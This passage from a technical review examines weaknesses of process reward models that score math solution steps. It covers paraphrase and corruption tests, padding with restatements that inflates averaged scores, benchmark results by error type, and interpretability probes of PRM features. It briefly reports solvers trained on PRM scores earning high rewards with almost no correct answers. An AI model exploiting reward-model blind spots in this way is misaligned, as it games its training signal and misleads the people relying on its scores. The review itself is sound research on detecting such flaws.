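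Rewarding sound explanations may improve the verdicts too. Kong and colleagues trained one verifier on verdicts alone and another on verdicts and explanations. The second rejected 72.1% of flawed proofs, compared with 67.3% for the first, and accepted valid proofs at about the same rate. The test set had only 94 proofs, so the difference comes from a few proofs.

Another approach uses the long informal passage that many solvers write before their final answer. In *Good Learners Think Their Thinking*, He, Mu and colleagues (2025) prompt a model to look for remarks such as "wait" or "I made a mistake" in solutions with a correct answer. The model then traces the mistake to its source and judges the steps in between. If the answer is wrong, the model marks as flawed the steps of the informal passage that reappear in the final write-up.

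This requires much less mathematical ability than checking each step, which is the purpose of the design. It also makes the labels depend on whether the solver detects and reports its own mistakes. Suppose the solver writes 60 − 42 = 24 and later uses the correct value, 18, without comment. Because the answer is right and the text contains no "wait", the false step can pass as correct. The scorer responds to the solver's account of its reasoning, so it can easily miss a mistake that the account doesn't mention.

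### Stating premises and conclusions in words

A proof may not have to become more symbolic before a model can check it reliably. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, tried rewriting proofs in a more structured form that stays in ordinary language. A model divides the proof into modules and states each one's premises, conclusion and argument. It then checks each module separately, assuming that any results cited from other modules are correct.

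One example is a solution to a 2024 IMO problem. An early step proves that a set S cannot contain both d and −d. A later step treats this as proof that all nonzero members of S have the same sign. That claim is stronger, since {1, −2} satisfies the first statement but not the second. In the original proof, several steps separate the early result from the argument that uses it. The rewrite puts them next to each other, and the checker detected the mismatch.

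On Hard2Verify, the method found about as many wrong steps as a direct check of the original proofs and raised 28% fewer false alarms. A model that received the whole rewritten proof in one call also did better than one that received the original. Checking the original steps one at a time, with or without the rest of the solution, did worse than the full method. These results suggest that unstated premises cause at least part of the difficulty with prose. However, some of the benefit may come from the extra work the rewriting model does on the proof.

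The advantage held for GPT-5.4 nano, GPT-5.4 mini and the full GPT-5.4 on a sample of research papers. Barkallah and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to check 16 AI-written proofs of research problems in which expert referees had identified 24 errors. A single run found 66% of the errors and the direct check found 54%, a difference of only about three errors. About 77% of the objections were justified with either method. On 100 research papers, eight runs with GPT-5.4 mini still missed roughly 40% of the errors that the papers' authors later corrected.

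## Rewording steps and corrupting their logic

Editing a single solution can show whether a PRM responds to wording or to logic. Comparing its verdicts on separate proofs isn't enough, because a flawed proof and a sound one usually differ in both. The baker's second step reads "Take away the rolls she sells: 60 − 42 = 18."

| Edit | Step 2 after the edit | What the score should do |
|---|---|---|
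| Change the wording, keep the logic | "Subtract the 42 rolls sold from 60, which leaves 18." | Stay the same |
| Change the logic, keep the wording | "Take away the rolls she sells: 60 − 42 = 24." | Fall |

A PRM that scores the reasoning should change its score far more after the corruption, which replaces one number, than after the rewording, which replaces most of the sentence. Testing this takes both edits, because a PRM that gave every step 0.9 would handle the rewording perfectly, and one that lowered its score after any edit would catch every corruption.

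### Eight edits to the same solutions

In *Reward Under Attack*, Rishabh Tiwari, Aditya Tomar and colleagues applied this paired test to Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and the 7-billion-parameter Skywork-o1-Open-PRM. They had GPT-4o edit solutions from ProcessBench in eight ways to create PRM-BiasBench, a collection of thousands of before-and-after pairs.

Four of the edits keep the meaning. Rephrasing, for example, changes a step's description of 2 + 4 + 6 = 12 from computing the sum of three terms to adding three numbers together, and keeps the equation. The other four edits introduce a fault. In one example of changed numbers, GPT-4o changes the distance to a man's workplace from 3 miles to 8 in the question, while the solution still calculates with 3. In an example of a false assumption, it adds the claim that a and b are both greater than 20 to a step about remainders on division by 20, without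 changing the calculation.

The table shows the mean change in the solution score, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Edit | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | Skywork-o1-Open-PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrased | −0.01 (0.03) | −0.02 (0.05) |
| Made wordier | −0.01 (0.02) | −0.03 (0.06) |
| Made more concise | −0.01 (0.02) | −0.04 (0.07) |
| Reordered within a step | −0.03 (0.08) | −0.02 (0.05) |
| False assumption inserted | −0.78 (0.35) | −0.15 (0.30) |
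| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 (0.25) | −0.45 (0.30) |
| Question shuffled | −0.32 (0.35) | −0.20 (0.25) |
| Question removed | −0.07 (0.15) | −0.20 (0.25) |

Rewording barely changes either score. The standard deviations are also small, so large rises and falls did not cancel out in the mean. A false assumption changed the Qwen score 78 times as much as rewording did, and the Skywork score 7.5 times as much.

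Only the false assumption damages the reasoning. The three edits below it change the question and leave the solution unchanged. Removing the question doesn't make a correct solution wrong, so a drop of 0.07 for that edit is hardly a failure.

The gap between the two PRMs on false assumptions may come partly from how Tiwari and colleagues computed the solution score. They used the minimum step score for Qwen, which is trained to find the first wrong step, and the last step's score for Skywork, which estimates the chance of a correct final answer. Suppose a false assumption lowers the score of the baker's second step from 0.80 to 0.10 and leaves the other two at 0.95 and 0.85. The minimum drops by 0.70, but the last step's score doesn't change. A high score is also reasonable for a PRM that predicts success, because the solver never uses the inserted assumption and still reaches the same answer.

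The validation was better suited to the rewordings than to the corruptions. GPT-4o checked that each reworded solution kept its calculations and conclusion, and that each corrupted one contained the intended fault. People then inspected the pairs whose score had changed by more than 0.5, which catches rewordings that broke the mathematics. But corruptions are most doubtful when the score barely changes, because an inserted assumption can happen to be true or irrelevant. Nobody inspected those pairs by hand, so some of Skywork's apparent misses could be harmless edits.

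### The dispute over shuffled questions

The paper's text and summary table give conflicting results for shuffled questions, where a solution is paired with the wrong question. According to the text, Skywork "reliably penalizes" these solutions, with a typical score change of about −0.8, while Qwen mostly does not. In the table, Qwen's score falls by 0.32 and Skywork's by only 0.20.

The Skywork figures in the table also leave little room for a typical change of −0.8. By Cantelli's inequality, the share of values that lie at least $d$ below the mean is at most

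$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + d^2},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. A change of −0.8 lies 0.6 below the mean of −0.20, and with $\sigma = 0.25$ the bound is 0.0625 / 0.4225, or about 15%. If the table is right, at least 85% of the mismatched solutions lost less than 0.8, and "reliably" is the wrong word.

A figure caption in the appendix also describes Qwen as missing inserted assumptions, although the table gives −0.78 for that edit. Skywork's entries for shuffled and removed questions have the same mean and standard deviation, which could be chance or a copying error. Checking the claim that the two PRMs have opposite blind spots therefore requires recalculating the results from the raw scores. The finding about rewording doesn't need this check, because the text, plots and table agree on it.

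### Are PRMs "fluency detectors"?

Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current PRMs "function as fluency detectors rather than reasoning verifiers", but results in their own table fit poorly with the first half of that claim. When the numbers in the question change, the solution remains exactly as fluent, yet the Qwen score falls by 0.85 and the Skywork score by 0.45. A score that depended only on fluency would not change. Qwen's score also usually drops sharply when an assumption is inserted, even though the inserted text reads smoothly.

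GPT-4o writes fluent paraphrases, so fluency hardly varied in the rewording half of the test. The near-zero effect of rewording therefore cannot show that PRMs ignore fluency. Testing that would require correct but clumsily worded steps, which PRM-BiasBench does not contain.

The second half of the label is easier to defend. The changes in Qwen's scores after a false assumption form two clusters, one near −1 and the other near zero. If every solution fell into one of these clusters, a mean change of −0.78 would imply that roughly a fifth kept their scores. A verifier should not miss a fifth of such faults, although some of those assumptions may have been harmless. The drop after a change of numbers could also come from matching the numbers in the solution to those in the question, the same shortcut that could explain the results of Xu and colleagues.

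The static results show that these PRMs are insensitive to paraphrase and respond unevenly to faults, which is a fairer description than "fluency detectors." The main support for that label comes from a separate experiment in the paper, where solvers trained on the scores earned high rewards with almost no correct answers.

### Adding steps that say nothing new

*EST-PRM*, whose reordering test showed that some PRMs depend on the order of independent steps, also tests two edits that add words. In one, Shihab and colleagues added new steps that restate earlier results, such as "Let me restate what we have so far" followed by a paraphrase. In the other, they put confident phrases like "Clearly," and "By definition," in front of existing steps. They used the same 4,687 solutions as in the reordering test, which answer problems from MATH500, GSM8K and PRMBench. About half of the solutions contain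 an inserted error.

For every PRM, the solution score was the mean of the step scores. Let a solution have $k$ steps with average score $\bar r$, and insert $m$ restatements with average score $\bar r_{\text{ins}}$. If the original steps keep their scores, the solution score changes by

$$\frac{k\bar r + m\bar r_{\text{ins}}}{k+m} - \bar r = \frac{m}{k+m}\,\big(\bar r_{\text{ins}} - \bar r\big).$$

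Adding restatements raises a solution's mean score exactly when they score higher than that mean. The flawed baker solution's invented scores of 0.97, 0.35 and 0.93 average 0.75. Two restatements at 0.95 raise this by 2/5 × 0.20 = 0.08, to 0.83. The correct solution has a mean of 0.87 and gains only 0.03 from the same two restatements.

Averaging step scores would reward this padding even if every step were scored perfectly. If each step scores 1 when it is correct in itself and 0 when it is wrong, the flawed solution averages 2/3, and adding two true restatements raises the average to 4/5. An added step cannot raise the minimum or the product if the original scores do not change.

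They usually won't stay put, because a PRM scores each step in the light of everything before it. If the restatements change the scores of the original steps by $\bar\delta$ on average, the full change is

$$\frac{m}{k+m}\,\big(\bar r_{\text{ins}} - \bar r\big) + \frac{k}{k+m}\,\bar\delta.$$

Shihab and colleagues leave out the last term. They found that the Math-Shepherd PRM's mean score fell slightly, by 0.027, and they attribute this to restatements that score below average. A small drop in the scores of the later steps would explain it equally well.

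### Which PRMs reward padding

The results use the same two measures as the reordering test: the drop in correlation with correctness and the share of solutions whose score rose by more than 10%.

| Model | Correlation before | Drop, restatements | Scores up over 10%, restatements | Drop, confident phrases | Scores up over 10%, confident phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd PRM | 0.381 | 0.128 | 22.4% | 0.011 | 6.5% |
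| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.434 | 0.089 | 47.6% | 0.015 | 13.9% |
| Skywork-o1 PRM | 0.412 | 0.048 | 11.8% | 0.020 | 9.5% |
| DeepSeek-Math PRM | 0.395 | 0.093 | 38.8% | 0.010 | 8.1% |
| RLHFlow PRM | 0.100 | −0.059 | 1.9% | 0.002 | 2.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct as judge | 0.340 | 0.010 | – | 0.006 | – |

Adding restatements raised almost half of the scores from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B by more than 10%. A score above 0.91 cannot rise that much, so the measure mostly concerns solutions that began with low scores. The paper's example adds two restatements to a three-step solution. At that ratio, even if both restatements score a perfect 1, the solution's mean score rises by more than 10% only if it began below 0.80. Many of the inflated solutions therefore probably contain inserted errors, though the paper doesn't report separate rates for correct and flawed solutions.

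The arithmetic of the mean does not account for the drop in correlation. If all solutions had the same number of steps and received the same number of restatements with the same scores, the new solution score would be

$$S' = \frac{k}{k+m}\,S + \frac{m}{k+m}\,\bar r_{\text{ins}},$$

a rising straight-line function of the old score $S$, and the correlation with correctness would be exactly what it was before. A drop requires something to vary from one solution to the next, such as the number of steps or the scores of the restatements. One troubling possibility is that a PRM gives a high score to a restatement of a false result ("so far, 24 rolls remain"), which would lift the flawed solutions in particular.

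The drop in correlation appears to come from the content of the added steps. When Shihab and colleagues inserted neutral filler instead, the Math-Shepherd PRM's correlation fell by only 0.012, less than a tenth of the drop caused by restatements. They call this smaller drop statistically insignificant, though their interval of ±0.005 excludes zero.

Adding confident phrases barely reduced the correlations. Some of these phrases carry mathematical meaning, such as "Without loss of generality," and a careful grader might well object to that one before a calculation like 60 − 42 = 18. Still, three annotators judged only 1.1% of the sampled solutions with confident phrases invalid, compared with 3.6% of those with restatements and 11.3% of the reordered ones.

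The RLHFlow PRM seems unaffected only because its scores already had almost no relation to correctness. This is surprising, since a PRM from the same project improved best-of-N accuracy by 8.2 points in Xu and colleagues' experiments. The difference in solvers may explain the low correlation, but so could a mismatch between the input format the PRM expects and the one used in this test.

Two of the rows also don't clearly identify their models. *StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) lists the Skywork checkpoint as an 8-billion-parameter model but cites model cards for versions with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. It identifies the DeepSeek model only as "deepseek-math-7b-prm" and cites the paper on the DeepSeekMath language model. The Math-Shepherd and Qwen rows are more trustworthy because their checkpoints are recognisable.

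### Why the two sets of results agree

The same sentence can have no effect on the solution score or a clear effect, depending on where it goes. Adding "so 18 rolls are left" to the correct second step is the kind of wordiness that changed the Qwen score by 0.01 in PRM-BiasBench. On its own line, the sentence becomes a separate step, and its score is included in the mean as a fourth number.

The papers also differ in how they score a whole solution. Tiwari and colleagues used the minimum step score for Qwen, while Shihab and colleagues used the mean. Adding restatements that score 0.95 raises the flawed baker solution's mean but leaves its minimum at 0.35. Padding therefore poses little risk when solutions are selected by the minimum, as long as it doesn't change the scores of the other steps.

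Some evidence conflicts with the claim that wordiness within a step is harmless. In *CoLD*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that duplicating a step's text or having DeepSeek-V3 rewrite it in a long-winded way raised its score, although the meaning stayed the same. They also trained a correction that removes the part of the score due to length. When Qwen2.5-Math-PRM chose among 16 solutions to each MATH500 problem, the correction raised accuracy from 45.0% to 49.0% and cut the average length of the chosen solutions by 44%.

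The direct comparison of original and lengthened steps is better evidence that the original PRM overrated length than the shorter choices are, since a solver's shorter solutions may be right more often. Duplicating a step is a much cruder edit than GPT-4o's light elaboration, and the PRMs were not all the same, so both findings can be true. PRM-BiasBench shows insensitivity to moderate paraphrase by a good writer, and nobody has shown how far that insensitivity extends.

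Deleting a step also changes the logic while keeping the remaining words. When the solution score is the product of the step scores, any deletion raises it if the other scores stay the same, because every factor is below 1. Removing step 2 from the correct baker solution raises the product from 0.65 to 0.81, although the solution no longer shows where 18 comes from. A PRM that is sensitive to the logic should counteract this by giving step 3 a lower score.

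Zheng compared deleting steps that the argument needs with deleting restatements or comments, using seven scoring models and 200 matched pairs each from GSM8K and MATH500. In all 14 combinations of model and dataset, deleting a necessary step raised the product of the step scores less often than deleting a restatement or comment. PRM scores evidently depend in part on whether the logic is complete. However, the two deletions in a pair usually came from different problems, so part of the difference may reflect the problems themselves.

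### Errors by type

*PRMBench* covers redundant steps as well as incoherence. Mingyang Song, Zhaochen Su and colleagues started from fully correct solutions in PRM800K and had GPT-4o insert eight types of fault. A ninth category contains several correct solutions to the same problem. Volunteers examined a tenth of the collection and judged more than 92% of the changes correct and reasonable.

The PRMScore combines two F1 scores, one for finding the faulty steps and one for recognising the good ones. *MedPRMBench* (2026), which uses the same measure for medical reasoning, gives them equal weight:

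$$\text{PRMScore} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,F1_{\text{err}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,F1_{\text{cor}}.$$

The table adds two PRMs from November 2026 to the original results. The first is the 4-billion-parameter model that Bao, Ip and colleagues trained using only final answers (*SPRM*, 2026). The second is the 14-billion-parameter version of GPRM, the generative PRM that also receives the later steps.

| Scorer | Overall | Redundant steps | Circular reasoning | Contradictions | Missing conditions |
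|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 83.8 | 80.2 | 81.7 | 85.0 | 81.6 |
| GPRM-14B | 74.6 | 69.5 | 64.8 | 76.1 | 65.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Thinking | 68.8 | 68.5 | 63.8 | 71.3 | 60.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 68.2 | 50.4 | 58.8 | 71.1 | 60.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 65.5 | 49.0 | 55.1 | 67.3 | 57.6 |
| SPRM-4B | 62.4 | 52.5 | 64.9 | 59.8 | 60.0 |

Redundancy is the worst category for both Qwen PRMs, and a model ten times the size gained only 1.4 points on it. The low scores are less of an indictment than they seem, because a redundant step is usually correct. Solutions in this category average 15.3 steps, of which 2.0 are redundant. A judge that accepted every step would have an F1 of zero on the faults and

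$$\frac{2 \times 13.3}{2 \times 13.3 + 2.0} = 0.93$$

on the good steps, for a PRMScore of about 46. The smaller Qwen PRM's 49.0 is close to that. It behaves almost like a judge that checks whether a step is true and never asks whether the solution needs it.

A PRM that does not penalise restatements gives them high scores, so padding a solution with them can raise its mean step score. Humans scored 80.2 on redundancy, so people can recognise superfluous steps when given the relevant instructions, but the training labels of most PRMs do not require this.

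A newer PRM from Bao and colleagues is meant to score a step by how much it contributes to the result, so that a harmless restatement earns little credit even in a correct solution. It still reached only 52.5 on redundancy. GPRM, another newer model, does much better, at 69.5. It can check whether later steps use the current one, and a step that none of them use is nearly redundant by definition. Its training may also have helped, since Zhang and colleagues trained it on solutions with deliberately inserted errors, and most of PRMBench was made the same way.

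The difficulty extends beyond small PRMs and beyond mathematics. In *MedPRMBench*, GPT-5.4 had the best overall score, at 75.4. Across the frontier models prompted as judges, redundancy was the hardest fault, with a score of 64.5.

Circular reasoning is a more serious fault, at least in principle. A solver might write that the baker fills three bags because 18 rolls remain, and that 18 rolls remain because she fills three bags of six. Both statements are true, but neither has independent support. *PRMBench* defines circular logic as reasoning that returns to an earlier step, and groups it with redundancy under "simplicity". A score in this column can therefore cover both unsupported arguments and harmless repetition. Every model in the table still scores at least 16 points below the human score, and GPRM leads in the other three columns but has no advantage over the much smaller SPRM in this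 one.

### Accepting too much

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* reports that, across all error types in PRMBench, the smaller Qwen PRM accepts 95% of correct steps but recognises only 31% of faulty ones. This seems inconsistent with the steep drop in its score after false assumptions in PRM-BiasBench, partly because the two tests count differently. A PRMBench solution contains about two faulty steps on average, and the minimum step score falls if the PRM catches either one. If each had an independent 31% chance of detection, the PRM would catch at least one of two about 52% of the time. PRMBench also counts redundant steps as faulty, and a PRM that judges only correctness should accept those.

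The scores also depend on the testing procedure. Skywork's 7-billion-parameter PRM scores 65.1 overall in the main results of *PRMBench*, but 36.2 in a later table of the same paper and on the PRMBench leaderboard. Bao and colleagues measured 43.3. In the later *PRMBench* table, this PRM accepted only 30% of correct steps. A different threshold for calling a step correct could produce such a gap, because a PRM that estimates the chance of success may score sound steps on a hard problem below 0.5. Differences of a few points between models from different papers therefore mean little. Comparing error types for one model under one procedure is safer.

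PRMs with higher PRMScores were not better at selecting correct solutions. When seven PRMs each chose among eight solutions to a problem, the rank correlation between PRMScore and accuracy was −0.05. The Math-Shepherd PRM, with a PRMScore of 47.0, selected correct answers 74.3% of the time, while Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, with a PRMScore of 65.5, did so 73.4% of the time. Song and colleagues take this as evidence that PRMs can pick right answers without detecting faulty steps. The Math-Shepherd result supports this interpretation. The correlation is weaker evidence because the seven accuracies all lie between 72.7% and 75.1%, so their ranking is mostly noise.

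## Internal features that drive the score

Rewording a step or deleting the question shows how a PRM's score changes, but not how the PRM computes it. The PRM derives the score from its activations, which are lists of numbers it computes for every token. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B has 28 layers, and each one updates a token's numbers using that token and the ones before it. If layout affects the score more than mathematics does, the activations should show signs of this.

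### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A linear probe tests whether a layer contains some piece of information in a simple form. Let $h$ be the layer's activations for a step and $y$ the quantity to predict, such as the step's score. The probe is a linear regression,

$$\hat y = w^\top h + b,$$

and its success on steps that it wasn't fitted to is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y - \hat y)^2}{\sum (y - \bar y)^2}.$$

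Perfect predictions give an $R^2$ of 1, and always guessing the mean $\bar y$ gives 0. A high value shows that the layer contains information about $y$, but not that later layers use it.

Single entries of $h$ rarely have a clear meaning, because networks seem to store more concepts than they have entries and spread each concept over many of them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo this. Its encoder turns $h$ into a much longer list of features $z$, and its decoder rebuilds $h$ from them:

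$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d z.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises

$$\frac{1}{d}\lVert h - \hat h\rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert z\rVert_1,$$

where $d$ is the length of $h$. The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second adds up the feature activations, which pushes most of them to zero. Nobody tells the SAE which features to learn, so researchers have to work out what a feature stands for by reading the text that activates it.

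An SAE also allows a causal test. One can set a feature to zero, decode the result and run the rest of the PRM on it. The change in the score is that feature's contribution.

### PRM guidance fails with reasoning models

Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, used probes and SAEs to investigate a failure of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B when it guides reasoning models, which write a long passage of attempts, doubts and corrections before their final solution. At each step, the solver wrote five candidates, each ending at a blank line, and the PRM picked one. The table shows accuracy, in percent, for a single unguided attempt and then with guidance.

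| Solver | OlympiadBench | MATH500 | Minerva Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 30 → 36.4 | 66 → 68.8 | 24 → 25.1 |
| Mathstral-7B | 17 → 24.6 | 40 → 54.6 | 11 → 16.2 |
| NuminaMath-7B | 19 → 21.6 | 43 → 52.2 | 10 → 14.7 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 11 → 18.8 | 36 → 48.0 | 11 → 19.5 |
| Qwen3-8B (reasoning) | 51 → 48.4 | 74 → 72.8 | 34 → 29.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 24 → 41.5 | 54 → 49.4 | 15 → 14.0 |
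| gpt-oss-20b (reasoning) | 47 → 46.1 | 72 → 70.0 | 15 → 14.3 |

Guidance helped the four standard solvers in all twelve comparisons, by 6.9 points on average, but hurt the reasoning models in eight of nine, by about two points. Some of these losses are tiny (gpt-oss-20b lost about two problems on Minerva Math), so the consistent direction is better evidence than any single figure.

The ninth comparison contradicts the paper's claim of consistent failure. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B rose from 24% to 41.5% on OlympiadBench, the largest gain in the table. Its guided score is also well above the 32% of problems it solved at least once in four unguided attempts, and no other guided result exceeds this mark. The result may be a misprint, but the paper doesn't discuss it.

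Without guidance, the same model scores 54% on MATH500, lower than the 66% of a standard solver of similar size. This suggests that some of its long solutions hit a length limit or ended in an answer the grader didn't recognize. If so, guidance could reduce accuracy just by making solutions longer, no matter how well the PRM scores the steps.

### What the probes found

For each solver, Dontsov and colleagues collected 12,000 steps with their PRM scores and trained a probe on every layer to predict the score. With standard solvers, $R^2$ was near zero in the early layers and peaked in the second half of the network. With reasoning models, it exceeded 0.6 from the second layer on. Because early layers mostly represent words and symbols, the team concluded that the PRM scores reasoning models' steps by shallow pattern matching.

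The result for standard solvers suggests that the PRM's scores don't depend mainly on particular words or punctuation marks. If they did, a probe on an early layer should have predicted the scores.

The result for reasoning models could also come from steps of the same solution appearing in both the training and test sets. A probe could then identify the problem from its vocabulary and predict that solution's usual score. One solution from these models can run to hundreds of short steps, so the 12,000 steps may come from few problems. Dontsov and colleagues don't mention keeping each solution's steps in the same set. Their probes also kept improving in later layers, so shallow information didn't account for the whole score.

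### Which features make up the 80 percent

To identify the shallow patterns, Dontsov and colleagues trained an SAE on each layer, using 800 million tokens of solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct and DeepSeek-R1. Each SAE has 32,768 features, of which about 60 are active per token. The team then analyzed layer 15, where the SAE explains 73% of the variance in the activations.

They looked for features that prefer the text of reasoning models. If $\bar a_R$ is a feature's average activation per token on that text and $\bar a_S$ its average on standard solutions, its preference score is

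$$\frac{\bar a_R}{\bar a_R + \bar a_S + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A score above 0.7 means that the feature is at least 2.3 times as active on reasoning-model text. They paired each reasoning model with each standard solver across three test sets, which gave 108 comparisons. A feature had to exceed 0.7 in at least 80% of 72 comparisons and then pass a statistical test on the other 36.

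Fifty features qualified, or 0.15% of those in the layer. Ten respond to mathematical content or to the way solutions discuss it. One of these is active on equations, and another on terms such as "remainder" and "perimeter". The other 40, the reported 80%, respond to whitespace, punctuation, Unicode characters and similar details.

The figure therefore describes only features that distinguish two kinds of text, not the PRM's features in general. Dontsov and colleagues selected these features without using the PRM's score and did not switch any of them off, so their study does not show whether the 40 formatting features affect the score at all.

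The selection also favors formatting features. Both groups of solvers worked on the same test sets, so both wrote equations and mathematical terms. A subtraction feature that is equally active on both groups' solutions gets a score of about 0.5 and is excluded, however much it affects the PRM's output. The remaining features mostly reflect differences between the two groups, and layout is an obvious one. Qwen's developers built the PRM from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, and the same selection might well find similar features in that model, which doesn't score steps.

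Two details make the 80% figure even less certain. The features counted as superficial include some that respond to mathematical symbols, Greek letters and operators, which can carry mathematical content. The paper also reports that 99% of all features have a preference score below 0.1 and hardly discriminate between the two kinds of text. By the formula, however, a feature with such a score is either inactive on both or more than nine times as active on standard solutions.

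How a feature correlates with an output is a poor guide to what happens when someone switches it off. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, measured this in four pairs of language models and SAEs. They switched off single features and looked at the cases where the output changed. Predictions from a correlation-based probe had the right sign in only 17% to 35% of them. (The rate can fall below half because such a probe sometimes predicts no change.) Predictions from the gradient had the right sign in 91% to 97%. For a PRM with score $r$, the gradient prediction for switching off feature $i$ is

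$$\Delta r \approx -z_i\, d_i^\top \nabla_h r,$$

where $d_i$ is the feature's column in the decoder. This takes one backward pass per solution. Dontsov and colleagues have released their SAEs, so anyone could now estimate what the 40 formatting features do to the score.

### Self-correction as another explanation

Reasoning models also differ from standard solvers in what they write, because they make mistakes and then correct them. In *Beyond the First Error*, Zhaohui Yang, He and colleagues (2025) separated solutions with correct final answers into those in which every step was correct and those in which the solver made an error and later fixed it. The table shows how often each PRM recognized the solutions as correct.

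| PRM | No errors | Errors, later corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork PRM 7B | 93% | 59% |
| Math-Shepherd PRM | 79% | 27% |

The proposed explanation, which is unrelated to whitespace, is that PRM training data usually stop at the first error or label every later step as wrong, so a PRM has little chance to learn that a solution can recover. But corrected solutions probably contain more remarks like "Wait", so the comparison doesn't rule out a stylistic cause.

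Other studies also find that long reasoning is hard for PRMs. *ReasonFlux-PRM* (2025) attributes this to training on finished solutions rather than on the thinking that precedes them. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (Yancheng He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeltaBench, a set of 1,236 long solutions to problems in mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning, with errors marked by annotators. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B was the best PRM at finding the faulty sections, but its F1 score was only 29.2. Prompted models weren't reliable either. The best of them, GPT-4 Turbo, scored 40.8.

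The scores were still somewhat useful for locating errors. The section that the Qwen PRM scored lowest contained an error 49% of the time, in solutions that averaged 16 sections. The F1 score is less favorable partly because it depends on a fixed cutoff, one standard deviation below the mean score. A PRM can rank the sections of a solution fairly well and still do badly with a cutoff shared by all solutions.

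The same PRM can help reasoning models if it intervenes less often. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (Liao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sampled 64 beginnings of 512 tokens each per problem and had the solver finish only those the PRM scored highest. A majority vote over the finished solutions was as accurate as a vote over all 64, with up to 70% less computation. Finishing a random subset would probably have saved some of this computation too, since a vote over 16 solutions is often about as accurate as one over 64.

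One of Liao and colleagues' solvers was Qwen3-8B, which did worse in all three of Dontsov and colleagues' tests. The PRM has less influence in Liao and colleagues' design, where it chooses once, than in Dontsov and colleagues' design, where it chooses at every blank line and a candidate may be as slight as "Let me check that again." Even a weak bias toward a certain style can greatly change a solution if it determines hundreds of choices in a row.

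### Averaging out features of overrated steps

In *Causal Reward Adjustment*, Ruike Song, Zeen Song and colleagues (2025) changed a PRM's features and measured the effect on its scores. In their main example, a solution includes the step 5 ≤ x ≤ −5 and 4 ≤ y ≤ −4. No number satisfies either condition, but the PRM gave the step a score of 0.973, and the solution ended in a wrong answer. They report that overrated steps of this kind occur in 49.5% of the failures.

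They attribute such scores to features that have nothing to do with correctness, such as stock phrases or the length of a step. To find these features, they trained SAEs on the Math-Shepherd PRM and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. They put steps that were wrong but had high scores in one group and all other steps in a second group. For each feature $j$ they then computed

$$t_j = (m_j - m'_j) \Big/ \sqrt{\frac{s_j^2}{n} + \frac{s_j'^2}{n'}}\,,$$

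where $m_j$ and $s_j^2$ are the mean and variance of the feature's activation over the $n$ overrated steps, and the primed symbols are the same quantities for all other steps. They selected features with $|t_j|$ above 4.

Instead of setting a selected feature to zero, they average over the values that it usually takes. They divide its activations across the dataset into bins, where bin $k$ has midpoint $v_k$ and contains a share $p_k$ of all steps. The adjusted score is

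$$\hat r = \sum_k p_k \, r(z_j = v_k),$$

where $r(z_j = v_k)$ is the PRM's score when feature $j$ has the value $v_k$ and the other features stay as they are. Suppose a feature is silent in 80% of steps and active in the rest, and that a certain step would score 0.90 without it and 0.97 with it. The adjusted score is 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.97 = 0.91, whether or not the feature was active in that step. The feature's own level then no longer gives one candidate an advantage over another.

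Ruike Song and colleagues neutralize one part of the PRM's computation. This directly tests whether that part affects the score, which the study of formatting features doesn't do. Song and colleagues call their intervention a backdoor adjustment, a statistical method for removing the influence of a common cause. That term is inaccurate because the PRM computes a feature's activation from the text, so the activation isn't a common cause of the text and the score.

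Three solvers used the adjusted scores to guide a beam search, which keeps several partial solutions at a time. Averaged over both PRMs and all solvers, accuracy rose from 57.3% to 60.2% on MATH and from 77.9% to 79.5% on GSM8K. It rose in all twelve comparisons, by 0.3 to 3.6 points, which is unlikely to be chance even though single runs could easily differ by a point.

The scores of wrong, high-scoring steps fell by only about 0.04 on average, and those of other steps barely changed. A drop of that size would lower the 0.973 score to 0.933, which is still too high to serve as a warning. But a search depends only on the order of the candidates, so small changes can matter when scores are close. In one case the score fell much further, from 0.813 to 0.618, and the search then found the correct answer.

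Neutralising randomly chosen features had almost no effect on the scores, so disturbing the activations is not enough by itself to change them substantially. A stricter control would neutralise features that influence the score just as strongly but don't mark overrated steps.

### Are these features stylistic?

The selection looks for features whose activity differs in wrong, high-scoring steps, and style is only one possible reason for such a difference. A feature might track subject matter, such as inequalities, that the PRM is bad at judging. It might even respond to the error itself. If a PRM weakly detected the error in "60 − 42 = 24" but still gave the step a high score, the feature that responded to the error could pass the test. Because the method uses the absolute value $|t_j|$, it also selects features that are less active in overrated steps, such as one that marks a successful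 check.

The accuracy gains rule out some of these readings. Neutralising features that helped the PRM detect errors should have made the search worse, so the selected features, taken together, probably misled the PRM. But a feature that responds to inequalities can mislead a PRM as much as one that responds to a stock phrase. Ruike Song and colleagues show how strongly some of the selected features are active in each group, but not what text activates them.

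Two edits to the step would show whether a given feature is stylistic. The first would correct the inequality to −5 ≤ x ≤ 5 without changing the wording, and the second would reword the step but keep the error. A stylistic feature's activation should persist after the first edit and change after the second.

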